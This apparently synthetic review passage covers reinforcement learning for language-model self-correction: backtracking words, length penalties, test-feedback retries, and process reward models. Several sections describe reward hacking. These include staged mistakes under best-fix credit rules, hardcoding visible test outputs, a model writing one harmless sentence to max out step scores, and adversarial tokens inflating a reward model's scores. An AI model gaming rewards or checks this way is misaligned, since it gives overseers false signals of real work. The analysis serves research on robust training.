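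Reinforcement learning can make the word "wait" a more informative sign of an error when a model has already picked up the word from a large amount of earlier training text. Kou and colleagues tested an OLMo-3 run with inserted arithmetic errors, and "wait" followed 47.1% of the errors before reinforcement learning and 73.7% after. Its rate after correct steps rose less, from 19.9% to 25.4%. This difference is better evidence of learned error detection than any word count, although the test doesn't show whether the model then repaired the errors.

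To build its final model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable reasoning traces before applying reinforcement learning, mainly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. It then repeated both stages with broader data. The first fine-tuned version solved 59.0% of AIME 2024, and the first round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%. The final model reached 79.8%, only 1.9 points above DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For a base model that already reflected on its reasoning, the extra stages improved readability and general usefulness much more than mathematics.

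### Training time and type of problem

More training doesn't reliably produce more backtracking, and a run's settings matter as well as its length. In the released OLMo-3 run, the frequency of "wait" rose from 4.9 to 17.0 per thousand tokens by step 1,900 and then fell to 12.4. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no KL penalty, the frequency fell to 0.81 times its starting level, whereas the released run had reached 1.58 times that level by step 400.

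d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro followed changes of strategy at 20 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The changes became neither more frequent nor more helpful over 1,000 steps of GRPO. This is limited evidence about longer or more effective training, since the model's accuracy on mathematics rose by only four points, from 31% to 35%.

Gains from reinforcement learning can carry over to new problems better than gains from fine-tuning. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on physics problems whose answers a program could check. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on traces from a larger Qwen model both raised accuracy on every dataset. Fine-tuning helped most on synthetic problems like those in training, while reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from teaching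 materials and research papers. These accuracy scores don't show whether either method taught the model to recover from mistakes.

On some tasks, an outcome reward shortens reasoning traces instead of lengthening them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO on audio tasks shrank responses to almost nothing because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. A model trained on such tasks has no written steps to correct.

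### How length penalties affect recovery

Long traces cost money and time, so developers often subtract a penalty for length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard form, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns

1 − c × number of tokens,

where c is a small constant. A recovery takes extra tokens, so a recovered trace now earns less than a clean one. How much this matters depends on the rest of the group. The table gives two invented groups of eight, with c = 0.00005, clean solutions of 2,000 tokens and recovered ones of 6,000.

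| Problem | Trace | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, two right | Right, no errors | 0.9 | +2.00 |
| | Right after a recovery | 0.7 | +1.43 |
| | Wrong (six traces) | 0 | −0.57 |
| Easy, all right | Right, no errors (seven traces) | 0.9 | +0.38 |
| | Right after a recovery | 0.7 | −2.65 |

Training still favours the recovery on the hard problem, but on the easy one it discourages the recovery more than four times as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer to the hard problem. Making c smaller doesn't help when every trace is right, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion and the advantage stays at −2.65. If the division by the standard deviation were dropped, as in Dr. GRPO, a smaller penalty would have a smaller effect.

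*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in a deployed model that generates search queries for recommendations. As training continued under a fixed penalty, the model lost its reasoning phase before it could produce well-grounded queries without one.

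*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty that depends on difficulty. It applies only when a trace comes close to the maximum length, and for right answers its strength is multiplied by

(share of the group's traces that are right)^γ,

where γ sets how quickly the penalty relaxes. With γ = 1 and one right trace out of eight, that trace pays an eighth of the full penalty, so a long recovery on a hard problem keeps most of its reward. Wrong answers pay a fixed share of the penalty, and traces that run out of room pay all of it.

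*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalises reflective words as well as length, and adjusts the penalty to the complexity of the problem. To justify this, it reports that two distilled DeepSeek models used more reflective words in wrong answers than in right ones on AIME problems, and that accuracy fell as the number of reflective words rose. These figures don't show that reflection causes wrong answers, because hard problems would lead to both more reflection and more errors even if every reflection helped.

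*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that some reflection is wasted. The researchers made reasoning models answer each question immediately, 64 times, to estimate their first guesses, and then let them reason normally. On the three main question sets, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer when the guesses differed more from its answer. To test for a cause, they let a 14-billion-parameter model reason until it first reached an answer, then deleted the question from its context. The model wrote 31% to 53% less after that point, and its accuracy hardly changed.

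Much of the later checking therefore seems to happen because the working disagrees with a poor first guess, not because the working contains an error. Existing methods for shortening reasoning reduced its total length but did not remove this link with the first guess. A model trained with a length penalty can thus reflect less often without reflecting more selectively. Inserting errors into easy and hard problems and measuring the fix rate at several penalty strengths would show how much useful correction the penalty removes.

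## Reinforcement learning with test results and other feedback between attempts

With outcome-only training, the checker's verdict reaches the model only as a reward, after it has finished writing. Other methods also report the failure to the model and let it try again. The report may be a failed unit test (a check that runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one), a compiler message, an error from a tool, or just "try again". The training loop has four steps:

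1. The model answers a problem.
2. A program checks the answer and ends the episode if it passes.
3. If it fails, the program adds feedback to the conversation, and the model tries again with its earlier attempt in view.
4. After a success or the last permitted attempt, the reward updates the model.

### What the feedback gives away

Even a bare "try again" signals that the answer is wrong, which the model would otherwise have to notice by itself. A failed test also provides an input on which the program fails, and an error message may show the line where the error occurred.

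The loop also protects right answers, because a correct answer ends the episode. Net gain therefore equals the fixed share, as in the prompting experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised for using this stopping rule. If a model ignored the feedback and drew a fresh answer each time, it would solve a problem within k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is its chance of solving the problem on one attempt. With p = 0.3 and three attempts, that is 66%. A fair test therefore gives independent samples the same number of attempts and the same checker.

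### RLEF

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 models on competitive programming problems, allowing up to three attempts per problem. In one example, the model has to find the largest remainder from dividing a number in a range by a smaller number in the same range. For the range 8 to 26, its first program prints 13, and the feedback gives the expected answer, 12. The second program tries every divisor and runs out of time. The third calculates the answer directly and passes.

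The feedback comes only from public tests, but the reward also depends on private tests hidden from the model. The reward is 1 if the last program passes every test and −1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.2 for any response without valid code.

The table shows the share of problems solved when a model writes three programs per problem, either independently or in sequence with feedback. CodeContests problems are the same kind as those in the training set, and HumanEval+ problems are simpler.

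| Model | CodeContests, independent | CodeContests, with feedback | HumanEval+, independent | HumanEval+, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% | 65.3% | 63.9% |
| 8B, after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| 70B, after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% | 78.6% | 80.4% |

Before training, feedback helped little more than drawing fresh samples, and it helped the 8B model less than fresh samples did. After training, feedback added 9.8 points for the 70B model and 6.3 for the 8B model on CodeContests, where most of the improvement from training came from better use of the extra attempts. On HumanEval+, feedback added 1.8 points for the 70B model both before and after training, so the model's whole 5.4-point improvement came from writing better programs on the first attempt.

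Fine-tuning didn't achieve the same result. Gehring and colleagues collected more than 300,000 successful conversations from the 70B model and fine-tuned both models on the final programs. With feedback, the fine-tuned models solved 10.0% and 27.2% of the CodeContests problems, slightly fewer than before fine-tuning.

### Sharing credit among attempts

Training methods differ in how much credit they give a failed program that leads to a successful fix. RLEF gives every attempt the full final reward, minus the reward predicted before that attempt. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) scores each attempt separately, so a failed attempt gets no credit for a later success. *MURPHY* (2025) samples several fixes for each failed program and passes back either the best fix's reward or an average.

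Suppose a first program passes no tests, and one of its four fixes passes them all. Ignoring baselines and penalties, and scoring failure as 0, the rules give these credits:

| Rule | Failed first program | Successful fix | Program right at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward goes to every attempt | 1 (in the sequence that succeeds) | 1 | 1 |
| Each attempt gets its own reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fix passed back | 1 | 1 | 1 |
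| Average fix passed back | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |

Giving a failed program the reward of its best fix treats a repairable failure almost like a success. *MURPHY* samples eight fixes per failed program. If each has a 20% chance of working, 83% of failed programs get full credit. The model then has little reason to avoid a deliberate mistake, although the mistake doesn't earn more reward than a right answer.

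*MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, warns that rewarding only the final or best attempt encourages models to make weak first attempts and rely on feedback. It therefore bases its reward mainly on the first attempt. *ExecCritic* (2026), a method for repairing real software projects, gives a larger reward when the first patch succeeds than when a later one does.

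The experiments don't show which rule is best, partly because they measure different things. Dao and colleagues found that scoring each attempt separately led to better first answers on grade-school mathematics than giving one reward for the whole sequence. *MURPHY* mainly tests performance after three attempts. On that measure, passing credit back to earlier attempts scored up to about six points higher than giving every attempt the final reward.

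But passing credit back can improve first attempts too. OLMo-2-7B scored 52.2% on HumanEval after three attempts when training passed back credit from the best fix, and 41.9% when it passed back the average. Most of that gap was already there on the first attempt, when the scores were 45.5% and 37.4%.

### Training with only "try again"

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models repeat themselves. When their single-attempt model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in about 70% of cases. They then trained models with a bare request to try again after each wrong answer. A right answer on attempt t earns γ^t, which with γ = 0.5 is 0.5 on the first attempt and 0.125 on the third. Repeated answers cost up to λ, through the penalty

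λ × (1 − number of different answers / number of attempts).

A late success earns less than an early one, so a staged mistake doesn't pay.

With five attempts, Qwen2.5-3B solved 88.5% of problems like those in training, compared with 79.7% for the single-attempt model. Liu and colleagues gave the single-attempt model five tries too, sampled independently, so extra chances alone don't explain the gain.

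The results on multiple-choice questions are less informative. On MMLU, the model reached 85.2% in five attempts, compared with 66.8% after single-attempt training. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random but never repeated an option would reach 100% within four attempts. The penalty for repetition encourages this process of elimination.

*Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with up to five attempts per problem. The model's accuracy rose from 45.6% with one attempt to 53.8% with four, while a model trained on single attempts gained little from extra ones. The improvement could simply mean that the model stopped repeating its wrong answers. In Dao and colleagues' training, where the retry message tells the model to try something else, the share of retries that repeated the wrong answer soon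 fell to nearly zero.

### Rewarding the written reflection

When a model fails a task, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (*Reflect, Retry, Reward*, 2025) ask it to write a short explanation of what went wrong and then try again. If the retry succeeds, training rewards the tokens of the explanation but not those of either answer. The aim is to teach the model to reflect well in general rather than to solve one kind of task.

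The tests used Countdown and APIGen, where the model has to call the right software function with the right arguments. Only wrong answers get a retry, so we can calculate the share of them that the retry fixes from the accuracy on the first try and the accuracy after the retry.

| Task and model | First attempt, before → after training | With retry, before → after training | Fix rate, before → after training |
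|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0% → 34.9% | 10.2% → 45.0% | 4.5% → 15.5% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% → 41.6% | 38.0% → 50.3% | 9.2% → 14.9% |
| APIGen, Qwen2-7B | 66.4% → 72.2% | 69.4% → 77.3% | 8.9% → 18.3% |
| APIGen, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9% → 68.7% | 70.9% → 74.9% | 17.1% → 19.8% |

Across all the trained models, accuracy with a retry rose by an average of 16.0 points on Countdown and 9.0 on APIGen. Better first attempts account for 12.3 and 7.8 of those points. The fix rate also rose in all ten cases, but a model that solves more problems at the first attempt would probably solve more at the second even without an explanation. Testing retries without the explanation would show how much it contributes.

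Training on reflections improved first attempts, but the gains seem specific to the task, because accuracy on GSM8K and MATH stayed about the same or fell slightly. Those results suggest little forgetting, but they don't support Bensal and colleagues' suggestion that the training improved reasoning in general. First attempts may have improved because a reflection can itself work out the solution, in which case rewarding it trains the model to solve the problem.

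### Tool errors and longer tasks

Software agents get feedback throughout a task, since each tool call or command returns a result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after training by starting both versions from the same points in a task. At ordinary points in a programming task, the trained model's next program was better than the untrained model's in 46.8% of cases. After the researchers inserted an error, it was better in 67.3% of cases. The trained model then solved the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

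This is stronger evidence of recovery than a higher overall score, because both models start from the same error. A weaker model wrote the inserted errors, but a smaller test used 191 tool-call errors that the two models had made themselves. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, and the untrained model corrected 27.2%.

Learning this skill made the model's early steps worse. With up to ten turns and eight tries per problem, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.0% of the programming problems and the untrained one 48.3%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse, at 29.2% against 34.0%. Similarly, the 8B RLEF model's independent programs got worse on CodeContests as its use of feedback improved. Zhu and colleagues reduced the weakness by varying the turn limit during training, which raised the trained model's score to 38.1% with a quarter of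 the turns and 61.2% with all of them.

Smaller models often respond to a tool error by repeating the same invalid call. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns each failed call by the current model into a new training problem, adds a diagnosis from a model trained to simulate error messages, and samples several recovery attempts. This raised Qwen3-8B's error recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

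Training with tools doesn't always teach recovery, though. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can zoom in on part of an image. Training mainly stopped the tool from causing errors on questions the model could already answer correctly, and did less to help the model correct its failures.

### Replacing the feedback with something uninformative

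Gehring and colleagues tested whether their trained models use feedback by replacing it with test results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. They still ended each conversation when the current program passed its own public tests. The models repaired far fewer errors, so they use what the messages contain. But the chance that at least one of ten conversations ended in a correct program fell only slightly, so some of the benefit of extra attempts comes from trying varied programs until one passes. Before training, the models often returned the same program even after feedback on its errors.

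İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a finer test on small models with no training in using feedback. It covered 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four new programs:

- Fresh samples, with no failed code or feedback, solved 26 cases.
- Retries that included only the failed code solved 8.
- Retries with the failed code and generic remarks, laid out like real feedback, solved 11.
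- Retries with the failed code and facts from the actual tests solved 26.

Real test results clearly helped more than the generic remarks, although the advantage reversed in a small separate sample. But they did no better than fresh attempts, and seem only to have offset the harm of keeping the failed code in context. Cheng and colleagues found similar harm from wrong drafts in mathematics. Testing a model under all four conditions before and after training like RLEF's would show whether the training makes feedback more useful than a fresh start.

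### Passing the visible tests without solving the problem

A failed test often includes the expected output, so a model could write a program that recognises the test's input and prints the expected output. RLEF gives this shortcut no reward because it bases the reward on private tests. *ExecCritic* hides the test's source code and gives no reward to a patch that modifies the tests.

If a wrong program passes the public tests by accident, the episode ends and the model can't use the hidden tests to repair it. The median CodeContests problem has just one public test. Giving feedback from up to 20 tests raised the 70B RLEF model's score on the validation problems from 37.5% to 40.4%, but it lowered the 8B model's score on the test problems from 16.0% to 14.4%.

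### Transfer to settings without feedback

Training with feedback can improve answers written without it. Dao and colleagues tested only first attempts, with no feedback. Qwen3-4B averaged 31.0% over seven benchmarks after training with feedback, compared with 28.8% after ordinary GRPO. In a test with a smaller model, doubling GRPO's group size or number of steps did not close the gap, so the benefit there didn't come only from more computation.

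Other methods aim for this transfer directly, as Chen, Xu and colleagues did. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the model feedback such as a runtime error, then train it to make the same predictions without that feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) likewise trains the model's first answers on revisions written after a critique.

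There is much less evidence that feedback training improves intrinsic self-correction. Liu and colleagues found that training with a "try again" message still helped when they omitted the message at test time. But the model got another attempt only after a wrong answer, so being asked again still signaled that it had failed.

Gehring and colleagues also trained an 8B model to write three programs in a row without any test results. It solved 12.2% of the validation problems and 10.9% of the test problems. Training with feedback reached 17.2% and 16.0%, and training on single attempts reached 10.3% and 9.9%. This suggests that most of RLEF's gain depends on the test results, although the version without feedback also kept writing programs after a correct one, so later programs could replace it. SCoRe did improve revision on HumanEval without test results, but it trained for that setting from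 the start.

A model could also learn to produce the feedback itself. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains a model to predict what its program will print and to fix the program if the prediction differs from the expected output. Training begins with real test results because the model might otherwise learn to ignore its own unreliable predictions. The model still needs to be given the expected outputs, so it does only part of the error detection itself. Learned scores for reasoning steps could provide feedback where no tests exist.

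Researchers could measure how well training with feedback transfers to intrinsic self-correction by giving the model the same neutral request to review every answer, right or wrong. They could then compare the shares of wrong answers it fixes and right answers it breaks with those from before training.

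## Rewards for individual reasoning steps

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, not just its final answer. Such scores could give feedback on tasks that have no tests. They could also distinguish an error from its repair, whereas an outcome reward gives both the same credit. Whether they encourage recovery depends on what the scores measure and how the developer combines them. Some common choices penalise a solution for a mistake even after the model has fixed it.

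### Step labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, and people marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct and reasonable, a positive step also made progress towards the answer, and anything else was negative. For labeling, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, because that model had missed an error in each one.

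In PRM800K, labelling stopped at the first negative step for nearly all solutions. This saved work, but it means the dataset has almost no labels for what a model writes after an error. A reward model built from it is therefore trained on many examples of mistakes but hardly any of repairs.

Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. In 2023, they solved 78.2% of a 500-problem subset of MATH by using this score to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, now gets 76.0% of the same problems right with one answer each, but the comparison between kinds of reward model is still informative. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions by step scores gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

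### Labels from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with sampling. A model writes eight continuations from the end of each step, and a program checks their final answers. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on hard labels, which were simpler to use.

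Hard labels are a poor guide to whether a step is correct. If each continuation succeeds with probability q, the label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁸.

A wrong step that leaves a 10% chance of success is therefore labelled good 57% of the time. On a very hard problem, a correct step that leaves a 2% chance is labelled bad 85% of the time. Using a model that recovers well from mistakes causes more wrong steps to be labelled good, because more of its continuations succeed despite the error.

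Researchers are still looking for better automatic labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that its labels led to better error detection than labels from sampled continuations. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) finds that a reward model trained on pseudo-labels was very poor at locating errors, and concludes that real step annotations remain important for this task.

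### Correct steps and promising steps

The human labels mainly record whether a step is correct, while the sampled labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. That chance can still be good after a wrong step if the model usually catches that kind of error. In Countdown, a legal move is a correct step, but it can make the target unreachable unless the model goes back. Restating the question is also correct but normally leaves the chance unchanged.

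A sound retraction should do well by either standard, since it is true and makes the model more likely to reach a correct answer. But some labelling conventions would count it as an error, because they mark every step after the first error as incorrect. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels steps this way, and *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* does the same in its evaluation. The convention is reasonable for a proof whose later steps build on the first error.

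### Accuracy at finding the first error

ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 solutions in which a model must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Math-Shepherd's reward model found the first error in 18.0% of the flawed MATH solutions and accepted 82.0% of the correct ones, which gives 29.5.

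The table shows average scores over the benchmark's four parts. The first three scores come from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues (October 2026).

| Model | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 56.5 |
| GPRM, 14B | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B without further training | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 |
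| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 |

Much of the improvement comes from models that reason in writing before they judge a step. Training on PRM800K gave a ProcessBench score of 56.5 with one base model and 83.0 with a newer, smaller one that already scored 74.3 untrained. ProcessBench no longer separates the strongest models well, since Zhang and colleagues list a score of 87.9 for o1-mini, a model from 2024. Other tests, such as PRMBench, are harder. The commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested on PRMBench found the first error only 47% to 49% of the time.

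Reward models that judge a step without seeing later steps can also mistake a useful exploratory step for an error. In an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, such a model placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases. Showing it the later steps reduced this to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising exploratory steps that later reasoning justified. This works well for finished solutions, but during a search the system has to complete each candidate before it can score the next step.

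### Ranking, steering and training

Developers can use step scores to rank finished answers, to steer a search or to train the model. Ranking changes only which answer the user receives. Using Math-Shepherd to choose among 256 DeepSeek-67B answers to each of 500 MATH problems gave 47.0% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for majority voting.

In a search, a program samples several next steps, keeps the partial solutions with the best scores and discards the others. This can fix a solution that has gone wrong, but the program removes the error without the model having to detect it. When the search is turned off, the model makes the same mistakes as before and doesn't correct them.

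Only training changes how the model behaves. Wang and colleagues used their step scores as rewards to train Mistral-7B, which raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with a reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 31.3%. These figures measure accuracy on single answers, so they don't show whether the model got better at fixing its errors.

### How scoring rules treat a recovery

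Suppose a model starts with a 0.6 chance of solving a problem. It writes a wrong step, which lowers the chance to 0.1, and then retracts the step, which raises the chance to 0.5. It finally reaches the right answer, which brings the chance to 1. The table compares this solution with a direct one and with one that never recovers.

| Solution | Chance after each step | Worst step | Sum of progress |
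|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Error, then recovery | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Error, then wrong answer | 0.1, 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

Scoring a solution by its worst step trains the model to avoid errors but gives little reward for fixing them. Suppose the model makes an error and then recovers, and its steps score 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The solution can't score above 0.1, whatever the model does after the error. The same rule would rank a wrong solution whose steps all score 0.4 above the recovered one. Multiplying the step scores gives the recovered solution an even lower score, 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05.

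These rules make sense when a score means "this step is correct" and nobody expects the model to retract anything. They fit poorly when a score means "this step leaves a good chance of success". Math-Shepherd's scores are of this second kind, but it still ranks solutions by their worst step. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last step's score for a reward model of the same kind. Under that rule, the recovered solution would score 1.

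Progress is the change in the chance of success from one step to the next. In the recovered solution, the changes are −0.5, +0.4 and +0.5. Their sum is always the final chance minus the initial one, so it is +0.4 for any route from 0.6 to 1. Recovering from a mistake therefore gets the same total reward as solving the problem directly, and the model gains nothing from a staged mistake because it first loses the reward it later regains. A rule that counted only the gains would reward staged mistakes, since it would give the recovered solution +0.9 and the direct one +0.4.

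The advantage over an outcome reward comes from crediting each step with its own change, not from the sum of the changes. Training therefore discourages the wrong step and encourages the retraction. If a later error makes the final answer wrong, the retraction still receives +0.4, whereas outcome-only training would make the retraction less likely along with the rest of the solution.

### Progress as judged by another model

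In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards should measure progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of solving the problem. The chance after a step depends largely on the steps before it, so a poor step in a promising solution can leave a higher chance of success than a good step in an unpromising one. A search that selects steps only by that chance may keep the poor step and drop the good one.

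In their method, the credit for a step is

Q + α × progress,

where Q is the chance that the model being trained succeeds from there, and α sets the weight of the bonus. They measure progress with a separate model or sampling procedure called the prover. If the model acted as its own prover, the bonus would add nothing, because standard reinforcement learning already compares each step with what the model was expected to achieve.

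The prover shouldn't be too strong either. One way to build a prover is to sample K answers and count a success if any is right, which turns a chance q into 1 − (1 − q)^K. Applied to the example above, this gives:

| Prover | Progress of the wrong step | Progress of the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Best of 4 | −0.63 | +0.59 |
| Best of 32 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

A prover that gets 32 tries at finishing a solution nearly always succeeds despite an error, so rewarding its progress gives almost no penalty for making the error and almost no reward for retracting it. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments, a prover that took the best of 4 tries worked better than weaker or stronger provers. When they rewarded a strong prover's chance of success after each step, instead of how much the step raised that chance, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question.

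In reinforcement learning experiments with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, a reward model trained to predict progress led to more than 7% higher accuracy on MATH than outcome rewards, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Earlier automatic step rewards had added only 1–2%. The trained models also solved more problems when given many independent attempts, so part of the benefit probably comes from trying more varied approaches. The experiments don't measure how often the models recovered from an error.

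### Progress within long reasoning traces

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea to reasoning models. They divide a trace into episodes, stretches of reasoning separated by words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". After an episode, they make the model stop and give its best answer several times, and use a checker to measure how often it is right. The episode's progress is the change in that accuracy. They add a bonus for progress to the usual reward for a correct final answer.

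This measure can distinguish useful revisions from cosmetic ones. A "wait" that changes nothing earns no bonus, and one that leads the model to abandon a right answer loses points. Qu and colleagues first used it to study DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on hard mathematics problems. In traces with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy didn't rise steadily with each episode and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and voting among several answers did better than letting the model continue.

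They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with a method they call meta reinforcement fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 46.0% | 55.0% |
| Outcome reward with length penalty | not reported | 50.8% |
| Outcome reward with progress bonus | 47.1% | 55.9% |

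Qu and colleagues describe the gain as two to three times that of outcome rewards, but the difference is only about one percentage point, on models that had already been trained extensively. The saving in text is larger, as the first model reached the same accuracy with 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than with outcome rewards alone. Unlike the length penalty, the bonus shortened reasoning without lowering accuracy.

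In another experiment, Llama models wrote a solution, named a faulty step and revised from there. The progress bonus reduced the tokens needed by a factor of 1.6 compared with outcome rewards. Although the models explicitly corrected their work, Qu and colleagues report accuracy for a given number of tokens, not what share of answers the revisions fixed or broke. Training with their method also takes more computation, because estimating progress requires extra answers, and they leave a comparison with equal total computation to future work.

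### Preferring a repair to a continued error

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, from August 2026, needs no process reward model. As described earlier, it trains the model to follow a wrong step with a continuation that corrects the error, c, rather than one that builds on it, w. The loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(w) / π₀(w))]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference copy, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the model starts out identical to the reference, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the correction becomes more likely relative to the continued error.

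The method, SFS-DPO, has two stages. The first stage uses 10,000 examples to teach the model to prefer a right step to a wrong one. The second stage, correction, uses 8,416 examples with the loss above. The corrections begin with phrases from a fixed list, such as "There is a mistake." A variant adds an explanation of the error, written by GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in accuracy for seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, calculated from the individual results.

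| Training | MATH (points) | GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial stage only | +0.90 | +0.31 |
| Both stages | +1.11 | +0.69 |
| Both stages, with explanations | +1.36 | +0.87 |

On MATH, the correction stage adds 0.2 points, or nearly 0.5 with explanations, so most of the gain comes from learning to choose better steps in the first place. Training on corrections without the initial stage lowered Qwen2-7B-SFT's MATH score from 53.9% to 53.1%.

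The paper gives no fix rate, and its behavioral measures don't show whether the models recover more often. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged 33.2% of its wrong steps. The same model trained with S²R flagged 54.6% but scored lower on MATH, at 48.7% against 51.0%. The paper defines its "self-correction rate" as the accuracy of solutions containing a correction, but discusses it as the frequency of corrections. For Llama, this rate fell from 37.0% to 28.8%, which doesn't indicate more recovery under either meaning.

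Another weakness of the training data is that every example in the correction stage contains an error, so the model is never trained on a case where it should continue without objecting. It could lower the loss by writing "There is a mistake" more often after any step, right or wrong. Adding pairs in which both continuations follow a correct step, and the one that objects is labeled as worse, would discourage this.

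### Exploiting the step scores

A model can learn to get high step scores without solving the problem. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. With Skywork's reward model, which estimates the chance of success, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's reward model, which looks for the first error, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the response's worst step gets a perfect score.

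To see what Skywork's reward model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. It had been 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. In a separate attack on the same reward model, adding 100 specially chosen tokens to wrong solutions raised their average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems not used to choose the tokens. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore".

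The training test was severe, because AIME problems are very hard for such a small model and there was no reward for right answers. It still shows a risk in training models to correct themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if step scores reward plausible steps, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Similarly, if a reward model gives higher scores to text that sounds like careful checking, training could produce cosmetic revisions, although Tiwari and colleagues didn't test this.

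### DeepSeek's objections and later replies

DeepSeek's researchers had helped to develop Math-Shepherd, but the company trained R1's reasoning without a process reward model. Its report on R1 gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Models also learn to exploit a learned reward, and retraining the reward model takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still considers process reward models useful for ranking answers and guiding search.

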